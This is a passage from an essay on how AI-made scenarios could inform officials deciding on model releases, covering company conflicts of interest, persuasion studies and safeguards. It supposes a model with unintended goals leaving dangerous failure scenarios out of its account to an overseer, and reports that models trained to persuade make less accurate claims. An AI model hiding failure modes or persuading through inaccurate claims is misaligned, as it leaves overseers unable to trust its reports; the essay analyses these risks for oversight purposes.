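An AI company that shows an official what its next model might do has a good deal to gain from her decision, a conflict of interest that ClimateGAN's flood images don't raise. The company may want the danger to look small so that she allows the release, or large because a frightening product seems powerful or because strict rules would be harder on smaller rivals. Anthropic emphasized a configuration error in its written letter to Congress about its hacking incidents, and a company presenting a film would have many more such choices about emphasis.

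An overseer who wants to know whether a model has goals its makers did not intend also has little reason to trust that model's account of how it might fail. A flaw in the model might lead it to leave out the scenario she needs to see, and she would have no way to notice the omission.

Conversation may be more persuasive than images. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models discussed political issues with almost 77,000 people. The researchers randomly assigned the models different instructions, such as to tell stories or to supply as much information as possible, then counted the factual claims and measured people's opinions afterwards. Instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive. Training and instructions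 that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports the same conclusion. AI persuaded people better than human experts did, but its advantage disappeared when researchers limited how much it could write. The number of checkable claims accounted for much of the difference between AI and humans, and also predicted which humans persuaded best.

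This is partly good news for an overseer, because it suggests that people respond more to information than to tricks. But she can't check dozens of claims during a short conversation, and in Hackenburg's experiments the most persuasive models were often the ones whose claims most needed checking. A model that tries only to inform her might do better, since the experiments tested models that people had instructed or trained to persuade, which an overseer has no reason to do.

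AI also lets people question and change a scenario, which a film cannot do. The 100 million people who watched *The Day After* all saw the same story, and they could not ask what would happen to the harvest. An official using an AI can ask that, change an assumption and get a new scene in seconds, or ask for the strongest case that the whole scenario is wrong. She can do this in her own language, and so can people in countries that nobody consulted. Bünzli and Eppler tentatively suggest that people who make their own pictures of a disaster may feel curious and reflective instead of manipulated. An overseer who builds the scenario herself would also learn how much of it depends on somebody's choices.

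She could guard against the conflict of interest by using a model from a company with no stake in the decision, though such a company may be hard to find in a small industry. People with access to the evidence could check the model's claims before she relies on them. A public record of her instructions would let others see which scenarios she asked for and which she ignored.
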